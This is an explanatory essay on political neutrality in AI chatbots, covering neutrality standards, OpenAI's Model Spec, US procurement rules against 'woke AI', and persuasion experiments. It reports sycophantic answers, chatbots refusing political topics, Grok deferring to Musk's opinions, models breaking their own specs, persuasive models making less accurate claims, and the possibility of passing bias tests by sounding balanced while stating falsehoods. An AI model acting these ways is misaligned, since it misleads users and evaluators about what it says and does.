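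Swapping the sides in a prompt is the hardest standard to bend in one party's favour, and ChatGPT failed it in 2023 when it wrote a poem about Biden but not one about Trump. But the standard requires only consistency, so a chatbot that justified every invasion would pass. The result also depends on what the tester swaps. Exchanging the United States for Russia shows whether a model favours one country, while exchanging "may" for "may not" shows whether it will argue both sides.

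Refusing to answer is fair only if it applies to everyone equally, and someone has to list the forbidden topics. A government could use that list to stop a chatbot from mentioning a massacre. Tailoring answers to the user permits sycophancy, since the chatbot would tell a person who thinks global warming is a hoax that he is right.

No single standard works well for all three questions. A company could follow the evidence on facts, describe several views on values, and check its work by swapping the political sides in a prompt. People would still disagree about which questions are factual, and about which moral questions are clear enough that a chatbot should answer them directly.

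### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are political positions too. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares. Nobody can verify that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still sometimes give a biased answer.

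Some of these arguments are weaker than they seem. The point about moderate views counts against a chatbot that always recommends a compromise, but not against one that describes the positions and recommends none. The point about silence concerns its effects, and unequal effects don't necessarily show bias. Few people would call a referee biased for treating both teams alike, even though the stronger team will usually win.

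The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was "undoubtedly impossible". He was surely right, and the same is true for chatbots. An accurate answer about the climate helps whichever party accepts the science, and this part of Hagendorff's argument is sound. But the critics of 2023 could object to the missing Trump poem on the grounds of equal treatment alone, without demanding neutrality of effect.

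Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways for companies to approximate it, each with a formula. One is refusal, written M(x) = ∅, where M(x) is the model's answer to a prompt x and ∅ is an empty answer. Another is "uniform neutrality", written M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where K and L are different sets of information about the user, so that a Democrat and a Republican get practically the same answer. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a model that shares their own bias.

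Uniform and reflective neutrality are nearly opposites. The researchers rate uniform neutrality as fair but say it gives users little control, while reflective neutrality gives them control but isn't fair. Uniform neutrality is also fairly easy to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel in effect measured it by adding a sentence about the asker's politics, and all six models they tested fell well short of it.

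The other approximations also have drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. *Embracing Contradiction* reports that refusals scored 100 per cent for safety but poorly for usefulness. Answers that covered every reasonable view were fair but risked overloading the reader.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", a standard that a survey can measure. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. Among the answers that all sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. If 80 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other approve of answer A, 65 per cent of each side approve of B, and 55 per cent of each side approve of C, the best answer is B.

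He rejects a simpler rule, that a chatbot should never change anyone's mind. A company could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model might learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, because any change of mind would count as a failure. If the facts favour one side, they ought to persuade people.

Maximum equal approval works better for questions about the death penalty than for questions about climate change. People who reject climate science may approve only of answers that overstate their case, and because approval has to be equal, their disapproval would limit the score of every accurate answer. They can call an answer fair without agreeing with it, which reduces the problem, but a stubborn minority would still have something close to a veto. Stray concedes that the method won't always give an ideal result and recommends it as a default where nobody has more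 specific knowledge.

### Wikipedia's rule

Stray describes his standard as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view", but the two differ in an important way. Wikipedia asks its editors to represent significant views from reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence in those sources, not their popularity with the public. A view that millions of people hold but few reliable sources support therefore gets little space. This lets Wikipedia state climate science plainly and still describe both sides of the death penalty debate.

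This moves the argument to which sources are reliable. Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and in October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie had Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. They gave the models an eight-point definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's rule, that included separating facts from opinions and not exaggerating fringe views.

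The models rated 39 per cent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 30 per cent of Wikipedia's. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was small in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to socially liberal ones.

A definition taken from Wikipedia might have favoured Wikipedia. To check, the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs, and 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. This mostly answers the objection, but it also suggests that the ratings depended more on each model's built-in standard of neutrality than on the written definition. Those standards varied widely, with Claude rating 25 per cent of the articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87 per cent, although both had the same eight points.

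### OpenAI's guidance to its raters

On 16 February 2023, after two months of complaints, OpenAI published part of its guidelines for reviewers, the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training. On controversial topics, the model should offer to describe the views of people and movements, but should not side with a party. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that it also should not "judge one group as good or bad".

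OpenAI's rules generally required the model to write an argument when a user asked for one. OpenAI gave the example of a request to argue for using more fossil fuels, which the model should fulfill without adding qualifications. The model could not argue in its own voice for things that had caused massive loss of life, such as genocide, but it could describe the arguments that historical figures had made for them.

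Under these rules, ChatGPT should have written Nate Hochman's case against drag queen story hour. It may have declined partly because the same guidelines barred content that attempts to influence the political process. A cautious reviewer could easily have applied that rule to a poem praising Trump, though a consistent one would also have applied it to a poem praising Biden. OpenAI told reviewers to favour no political group and met them weekly to answer questions, but reviewers still had to decide which rule applied to each request.

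### Altman's case for user choice

OpenAI also planned to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour, as Bass (2023) reported the same day. Altman explained why in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that March. He argued that no two people would ever agree that one model was unbiased on every topic, so users should get more control. Society would set broad limits, and each person could choose within them.

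Letting users customise ChatGPT has advantages, because it allows for disagreement about neutrality and reduces a company's power over what a billion people read. But OpenAI warned that taking customisation to an extreme would produce sycophantic AIs that amplify what people already believe. User choice is easier to defend on the death penalty than on the climate, where users' values don't change the facts.

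It also leaves the company to choose a default, which most people will probably never change. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* asked the public whether a chatbot should by default reflect the median person in the world, the median person in the user's country, or someone else. GPT-4o's answers to a values survey most resembled those of Finns, and matched neither the median person in the world nor the median American.

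### The Model Spec

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the principles "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. The second is very close to the rule that Stray rejected. In February 2025 OpenAI revised the document to embrace what *Sharing the latest Model Spec* called "intellectual freedom" and to make models more willing to discuss controversial subjects. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive"* objected that rolling back protections was itself a political stance.

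The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out the policy in detail under the heading "Seek the truth together". It divides questions by type:

- On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the evidence and stress the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
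- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

The climate question is plainly one of fact, and the death penalty resembles euthanasia. Conquest is harder to place. A model could describe the law and the arguments without taking a stance, or condemn conquest as it would slavery, and OpenAI gives no example that shows which it should do.

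The instruction on how much attention each view should get has another gap. The model should divide its attention among views "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and this wording, unlike Wikipedia's rule, doesn't settle which counts for more.

Many of the Spec's examples read like replies to the complaints of 2023. Asked whether it believes in affirmative action, the model may say that it has no opinion and offer several perspectives. In early 2023, ChatGPT told Alexander Zubatov that it was generally better to be in favour. Asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the model should answer "Yes". Aaron Sibarium had asked the same question about a worse offence. If asked, the model should write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while noting the millions of deaths. If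 a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", it should try to change the user's mind.

OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda", and gives the Tiananmen Square massacre as its example. But it lets developers change the default. A company could build an app on OpenAI's model and instruct it to oppose affirmative action without telling the app's users. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where outside developers' settings must not leave people with biased or incomplete information.

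### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Most of the detailed style guidance is gone, but objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

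ChatGPT should therefore answer objectively on contested topics unless someone asks it to take a side, and a user who says "I'm a conservative Republican" has not asked it to. The ban on guessing mostly spells out an older rule, since the 2025 version already made objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction could change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

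The new Spec adds an instruction to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, which may make the rule harder to follow. If a user has spent months complaining about immigration, the model should use those complaints to understand a new question, but it shouldn't slant its answer to match them. In the Princeton group's test, ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party.

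### Other companies' rules

Anthropic's policy is close to OpenAI's. In its 2025 account of how it measures political bias, the company asked Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should represent several perspectives. The companies differ more in how they write their rules. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's detailed guidelines with Anthropic's training on broad principles and traits such as "open-mindedness", and Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 rewrite, if anything, widened the difference.

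Under Google's guidelines, Gemini should give multiple perspectives on subjects such as politics and religion unless the user requests one view. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it conceded that leading models had historically leaned left. It wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue and favour neither.

xAI puts more weight on truth than on balance. Its instructions to Grok in July 2025 resemble the standard of expert consensus, with the model's own judgment in place of the experts'. This can work only if that judgment is good and independent, which Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions put in doubt.

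### Where the models break the rules

These policies differ less than the chatbots' behaviour does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ask their chatbots to give several perspectives on contested questions, but in the Post's test only Gemini did so consistently. Llama 4 did worst in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, despite Meta's stated aim.

The clearest breach concerns taxes. One of the Spec's examples from October 2025 is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", and the approved answer gives the case for and then the case against. Eight months later, GPT-5.5's answer to the Post supported higher taxes on the wealthy.

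OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*) had measured how well models complied with it, using 596 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent.

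Those figures reveal little about politics, because the prompts cover 225 different parts of the Spec, with fewer than three prompts for each. The prompts are also simple, everyday requests, whereas OpenAI's separate test of political bias found the most problems with emotionally charged ones. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article from October 2025, pointed out that this separate test examines the model's conduct, such as whether it voices personal opinions or echoes a user's anger. A chatbot could therefore do well on the test by sounding calm and balanced, even if what it said about the climate was false.

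## United States government rules against "woke AI"

Companies can change their own rules on politics, but they also have to sell their models, and the United States government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, according to *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Since July 2025, President Trump has required federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and politically neutral.

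### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. He said that day that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order begins with three examples of biased output and names no companies. The first is Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope. The second is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. The third is a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three examples concern pictures, but the binding part of the order covers only models that write text. The Trump administration cited none of the studies that had by then measured chatbots' political lean.

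The binding part sets out the two Unbiased AI Principles:

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

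The exception at the end allows a model to write a one-sided essay if the user asks for one. It also allows a developer to build in a political judgment if users can easily find out about it, and the order lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. An openly conservative or openly progressive chatbot could therefore qualify.

The order bans developers from "intentionally" building partisan judgments into their models. The evidence on training suggests that most of the left lean in chatbots is an unplanned by-product of their sources and raters, and the ban doesn't cover that kind of lean. The order's broader demand for "neutral" tools that do not "manipulate" responses might cover it, but "manipulate" also suggests intent. The order probably won't keep left-leaning models out of the government.

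Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

### The budget office's memo

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, 120 days to explain how this would work. Its director issued the explanation on 11 December, three weeks late, in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo, known as M-26-04, repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

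The memo covers every language model an agency buys, including those inside other software. It exempts national security systems, models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies need to follow the guidance for image generators only "where practicable", which Crowell & Moring find notable given the order's criticism of AI-generated pictures.

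An agency buying a model goes through these steps:

1. It asks the vendor for four things: a policy on acceptable uses, a model card or similar document (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model), guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.
2. If it needs more, for example because the public will use the chatbot, it may ask about training, system prompts, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts on political topics.
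3. It writes the relevant requirements into the contract and identifies them as "material", meaning that the vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them.
4. If the vendor then refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

These terms apply to new purchases from the date of the memo. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

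Vendors can supply all four compulsory items without testing their models for political bias, because bias tests are on the optional list. Many developers already publish at least some of this material. Some news coverage overstated the requirements. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors had to measure and disclose their models' political bias.

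The paperwork still carries risks. Crowell & Moring warn that a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement could lose the contract, face a challenge from a losing bidder, or be liable under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Vendors therefore have good reason not to promise more neutrality than they can demonstrate.

### How agencies have applied it

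The Energy Department issued its instructions on 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the deadline. They apply to purchases in which AI is a main part. For now, they exclude the contracts for running the department's national laboratories, because the policy is hard to apply to research.

The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is much stricter than the memo. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The rule also covers unintentional bias. Vendors must test for political and demographic bias, check every year that the model still complies, and correct at their own expense any serious bias the government finds. A vendor that misses a correction deadline can lose its payment or the contract, and the failure can count against it in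 later bids.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, moved in the opposite direction. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have let the government test a model for bias without revealing its methods and then suspend or end the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June version did not name DEI, as the first draft had.

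Contractors still objected. Many of them sell software that runs on another company's model, and a coalition told the GSA that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, August 2026).

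The GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October, though formal rulemaking still has to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause drops most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and they have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) adds that the government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's bill for removing the model can't exceed 25 per cent of the order.

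The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on 20 October, seven months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo that requires compliance but leaves the details to each part of the department. The memo includes a form for choosing which documents to request and wording for solicitations and contracts that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

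No agency appears to have publicly refused or ended a contract because a model was politically biased. The government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in 2026, but that dispute was about the company's limits on how the Pentagon could use them, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains.

### What vendors have to prove

| Document | What it requires | Who tests for bias |
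|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them | Nobody in particular |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, with four documents | The vendor, if an agency asks for results |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The vendor, with a yearly check |
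| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective | The government, if it chooses |

None of these documents specifies a test or a passing score. If an agency asked about an OpenAI model, the vendor could cite OpenAI's estimate that almost none of ChatGPT's answers are biased, and a competitor could cite the Washington Post's finding that most of GPT-5.5's political answers were one-sided. Officials would have no rule for deciding which finding to rely on, so two agencies could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

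The Energy Department's clause comes closest to prescribing a test, but it requires evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions. Its two principles can also conflict, and the clause doesn't specify which comes first. For example, an accurate answer about whether burning coal warms the planet puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage.

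The GSA may use its own tests. ACT, a trade association, asked the agency in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) to disclose the benchmarks when it signs a contract. The request is reasonable because a company can't aim for a standard it has never seen. But if the GSA published every question, developers could train their models on them, and good scores would mean little. The agency could publish the grading rules, the passing score and some sample questions, and keep the other questions secret.

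### The case for the order and the case against it

*Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* (Rozenshtein, 2025) mostly defends the order's two principles on the grounds that a buyer is entitled to ask for accuracy. For example, an agency that uses a chatbot to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation needs one that treats supporters and opponents fairly, whichever party is in power. Rozenshtein, a law professor who has little sympathy for Trump, accepts that complete neutrality is impossible. But he thinks a chatbot can achieve "weak" neutrality by not taking firm positions on contested issues unless someone asks, or at least by making clear when it is taking one. He particularly likes the requirement to admit uncertainty.

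This defence depends on the government applying the rules honestly. Rozenshtein himself warned that officials could use them to punish companies they consider too left-wing.

Many critics object that the terms are too vague. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations told the GSA that nobody had explained how developers should implement or measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity". The government could therefore decide whether a model complied, and developers might change their models to suit whoever was in office.

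One defense of the vague terms is that a precise definition would also be dangerous. A detailed federal list of neutral answers on abortion and immigration would give officials more control over what chatbots write. The order directs the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" and to let vendors take different approaches. But this argument holds only where the penalties are mild. It is fairly convincing for a memo that mostly requests documents, but much less so for a clause that lets an agency withhold payment.

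The GSA's final clause partly satisfied some critics. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, welcomed the change and said it reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test models for bias, but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less opportunity than under the earlier drafts.

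Other critics think the order pushes models to the right. Samir Jain, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in a news report carried by Jewish World Review that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The order's introduction criticizes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and doesn't mention that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" two weeks earlier. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) concluded that companies would in practice have to conform to the administration's ideology.

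Defenders of the order can answer that its introduction isn't binding, that the ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, and that the budget office removed the reference to DEI. They are mostly right about the text, but officials still have to interpret "ideological dogma," and the order's only example is DEI.

There is little sign so far that the order has moved the leading chatbots to the right. Only Grok had moved that way in Brookings' 2025 tests, and GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the Post's June 2026 test. But these tests wouldn't detect a change in a version sold only to the government, or a company's decision to drop a feature that might annoy the White House.

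Some conservatives and libertarians also have doubts about the order. R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from a free-market think tank, praises the administration's broader AI plan but raises the concern that the order is government overreach. The order's supporters might also object to how a later president uses the same power. According to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, President Biden's order on AI warned that these systems had deepened inequities and discrimination. A Democratic successor could write that concern into the definition of an unbiased model.

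### Does a purchasing rule violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish or compel speech. Rozenshtein thinks the amendment probably protects chatbots' answers, either as the developer's speech or as something users have a right to receive. Whether the order is legal then depends on which of two Supreme Court cases it resembles more.

In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Court allowed the government to fund family planning services on the condition that they not discuss abortion, because the government may decide what its own money pays for. In *USAID v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups fighting HIV to pledge to oppose prostitution, because the government was using its money to control what those groups said for themselves.

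Rozenshtein argues that the order falls under *Rust* because it works as a product specification. It covers only the models the government buys, and a vendor may sell a completely different chatbot to everyone else.

A developer could object that maintaining two models is impractical, so a rule for the government's model would in effect apply to everyone's. Rozenshtein answers that the order targets judgments developers build in on purpose, mostly in post-training, and that a company can post-train one base model differently for different customers. He also argues that the order is easy to satisfy, since disclosing the system prompt or similar documents may be enough.

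Both answers are weaker when applied to the Energy Department's clause, which covers unintended bias and requires vendors to correct it rather than just disclose it. But a separate government version may cost less than developers would claim. A vendor could add a short instruction to be neutral to the government's system prompt without changing anyone else's chatbot. A similar instruction reduced slant in Westwood's tests.

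The government's legal position would be much weaker if it cancelled a contract because it disliked a company's public chatbot or its executives' opinions. The Supreme Court has ruled against officials who ended a trash hauler's contract because he had criticised them.

### Missouri and Colorado

States have tried to influence chatbots that they aren't buying, which makes the constitutional problem harder to avoid. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta under a state law against deceptive business practices. According to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the main evidence was that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last when asked to compare the five most recent presidents' records on antisemitism.

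Bailey believed this contradicted "objective historical facts", because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. He asked for all internal records on how the companies select or censor what goes into their models. He also suggested that the companies might lose the federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

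A deception case would be hard to win on this evidence. The user asked for a ranking on antisemitism, which requires a judgment about whether a president's policy towards Israel should outweigh everything else. A company could face legal trouble if it advertised a chatbot as neutral while knowing that it wasn't, but one answer about Trump can't prove that.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasted Bailey's inquiry with the House Republicans' subpoenas that March. The subpoenas concerned alleged pressure from the Biden administration to censor AI products, whereas Bailey was in effect complaining that four of the industry's largest companies hadn't censored theirs enough. Bailey has since left office, and the inquiry has no publicly reported result.

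The Trump administration sided with Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit against Colorado. xAI sued in April 2026 over a new state law that requires developers of AI systems, and the businesses that use them, to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would make it alter training data and system prompts to fit the state's views on fairness and race. If a court agrees, Colorado will have to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way possible, a test that few laws pass. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also called key terms in the law unconstitutionally vague. EPIC made a similar objection to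 the federal principles.

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

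xAI's free-speech argument is stronger for some uses of a model than for others. An employer that lets a model reject black applicants is discriminating, whether or not the model's output counts as speech. A chatbot's opinion of a president is much closer to the political speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, so if xAI's argument succeeds in Colorado, OpenAI could use it against a demand like Missouri's.

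## Whether slanted answers change what people believe

A slanted answer can change an opinion only if somebody asks a political question, reads the reply and finds it convincing, and the change must last until polling day to affect an election. Researchers have run experiments on each step, but mostly with chatbots far more one-sided than ChatGPT normally is. In the largest experiments they told the model to persuade people, and in others to take a side. There is much less evidence about the mild slant that readers find in ordinary answers.

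### How many people ask about politics

By 2026, 49 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Far fewer use one for politics. In October 2026, 8 per cent told Pew they were asking chatbots about that year's elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 per cent planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68 per cent expected to use news articles (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

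Company records show that politics is a small part of everyday use. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that it made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, roughly the same as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. A broader count by Anthropic in late September found that 5.75 per cent of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 included a request for a voting recommendation. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's. These figures also count conversations, not people, so someone who asks one political question in 200 chats would still be part of Pew's 8 per cent.

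Trust is harder to measure. In Pew's 2026 survey, 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40 per cent expected a negative one, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). But people who expect AI to harm society may still believe the answers it gives them.

### Chatbots told to take a side

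For the University of Washington experiment in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the ChatGPT model GPT-3.5. The researchers created the biased versions with hidden instructions and didn't tell participants that the model might be biased.

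In one task, people gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, before and after asking the chatbot about them. Most used it like a search engine, and 81 per cent began by asking what the subject was. In five of eight comparisons, people who had used a biased version moved significantly further towards its side than those who had used the neutral one. For example, on subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift than Democrats who used the neutral one.

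In the other task, people played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. The table gives the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot opposed their party.

| Who used which version | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
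| Republicans, liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are too large to attribute to chance. The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently. For instance, the conservative version stressed citizens' safety, and the liberal one stressed equity.

The paper recommends teaching people about AI as a defence, but its evidence for this is weak. People who said they knew more about AI than the general public seemed less affected in a few comparisons. Only one of these, among Democrats, was statistically significant at the usual level, and the researchers call the finding a hypothesis. The analysis may also be flawed. The paper describes AI knowledge as a control variable, and if it was used that way, the result shows that knowledgeable Democrats moved further left on average, not that the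 biased versions had less effect on them.

Just over half of the people who used a biased version recognised that it was biased, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of the users who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing the bias.

Writing assistants can influence people through the text they suggest, even without answering questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to suggest text for one side. The suggestions influenced what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

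A larger study followed in March 2026. It had more than 2,500 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. If a writer typed "In my view", the software might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the software's position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was apparently enough. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

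### Chatbots told to persuade

The large experiments of 2025 tested deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no such conversation.

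Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. But when GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

This result gives some support to concerns about slant in ordinary answers, because a chatbot that lists evidence for only one side is using the method that worked best. But an ordinary answer is much shorter than a nine-minute debate, and the chatbot isn't trying to overcome the reader's objections.

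In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with political advertising in American experiments on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Conversations with chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute. The researchers also paid participants to sit through the conversations, which people might not do otherwise.

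### Eight weeks of hints

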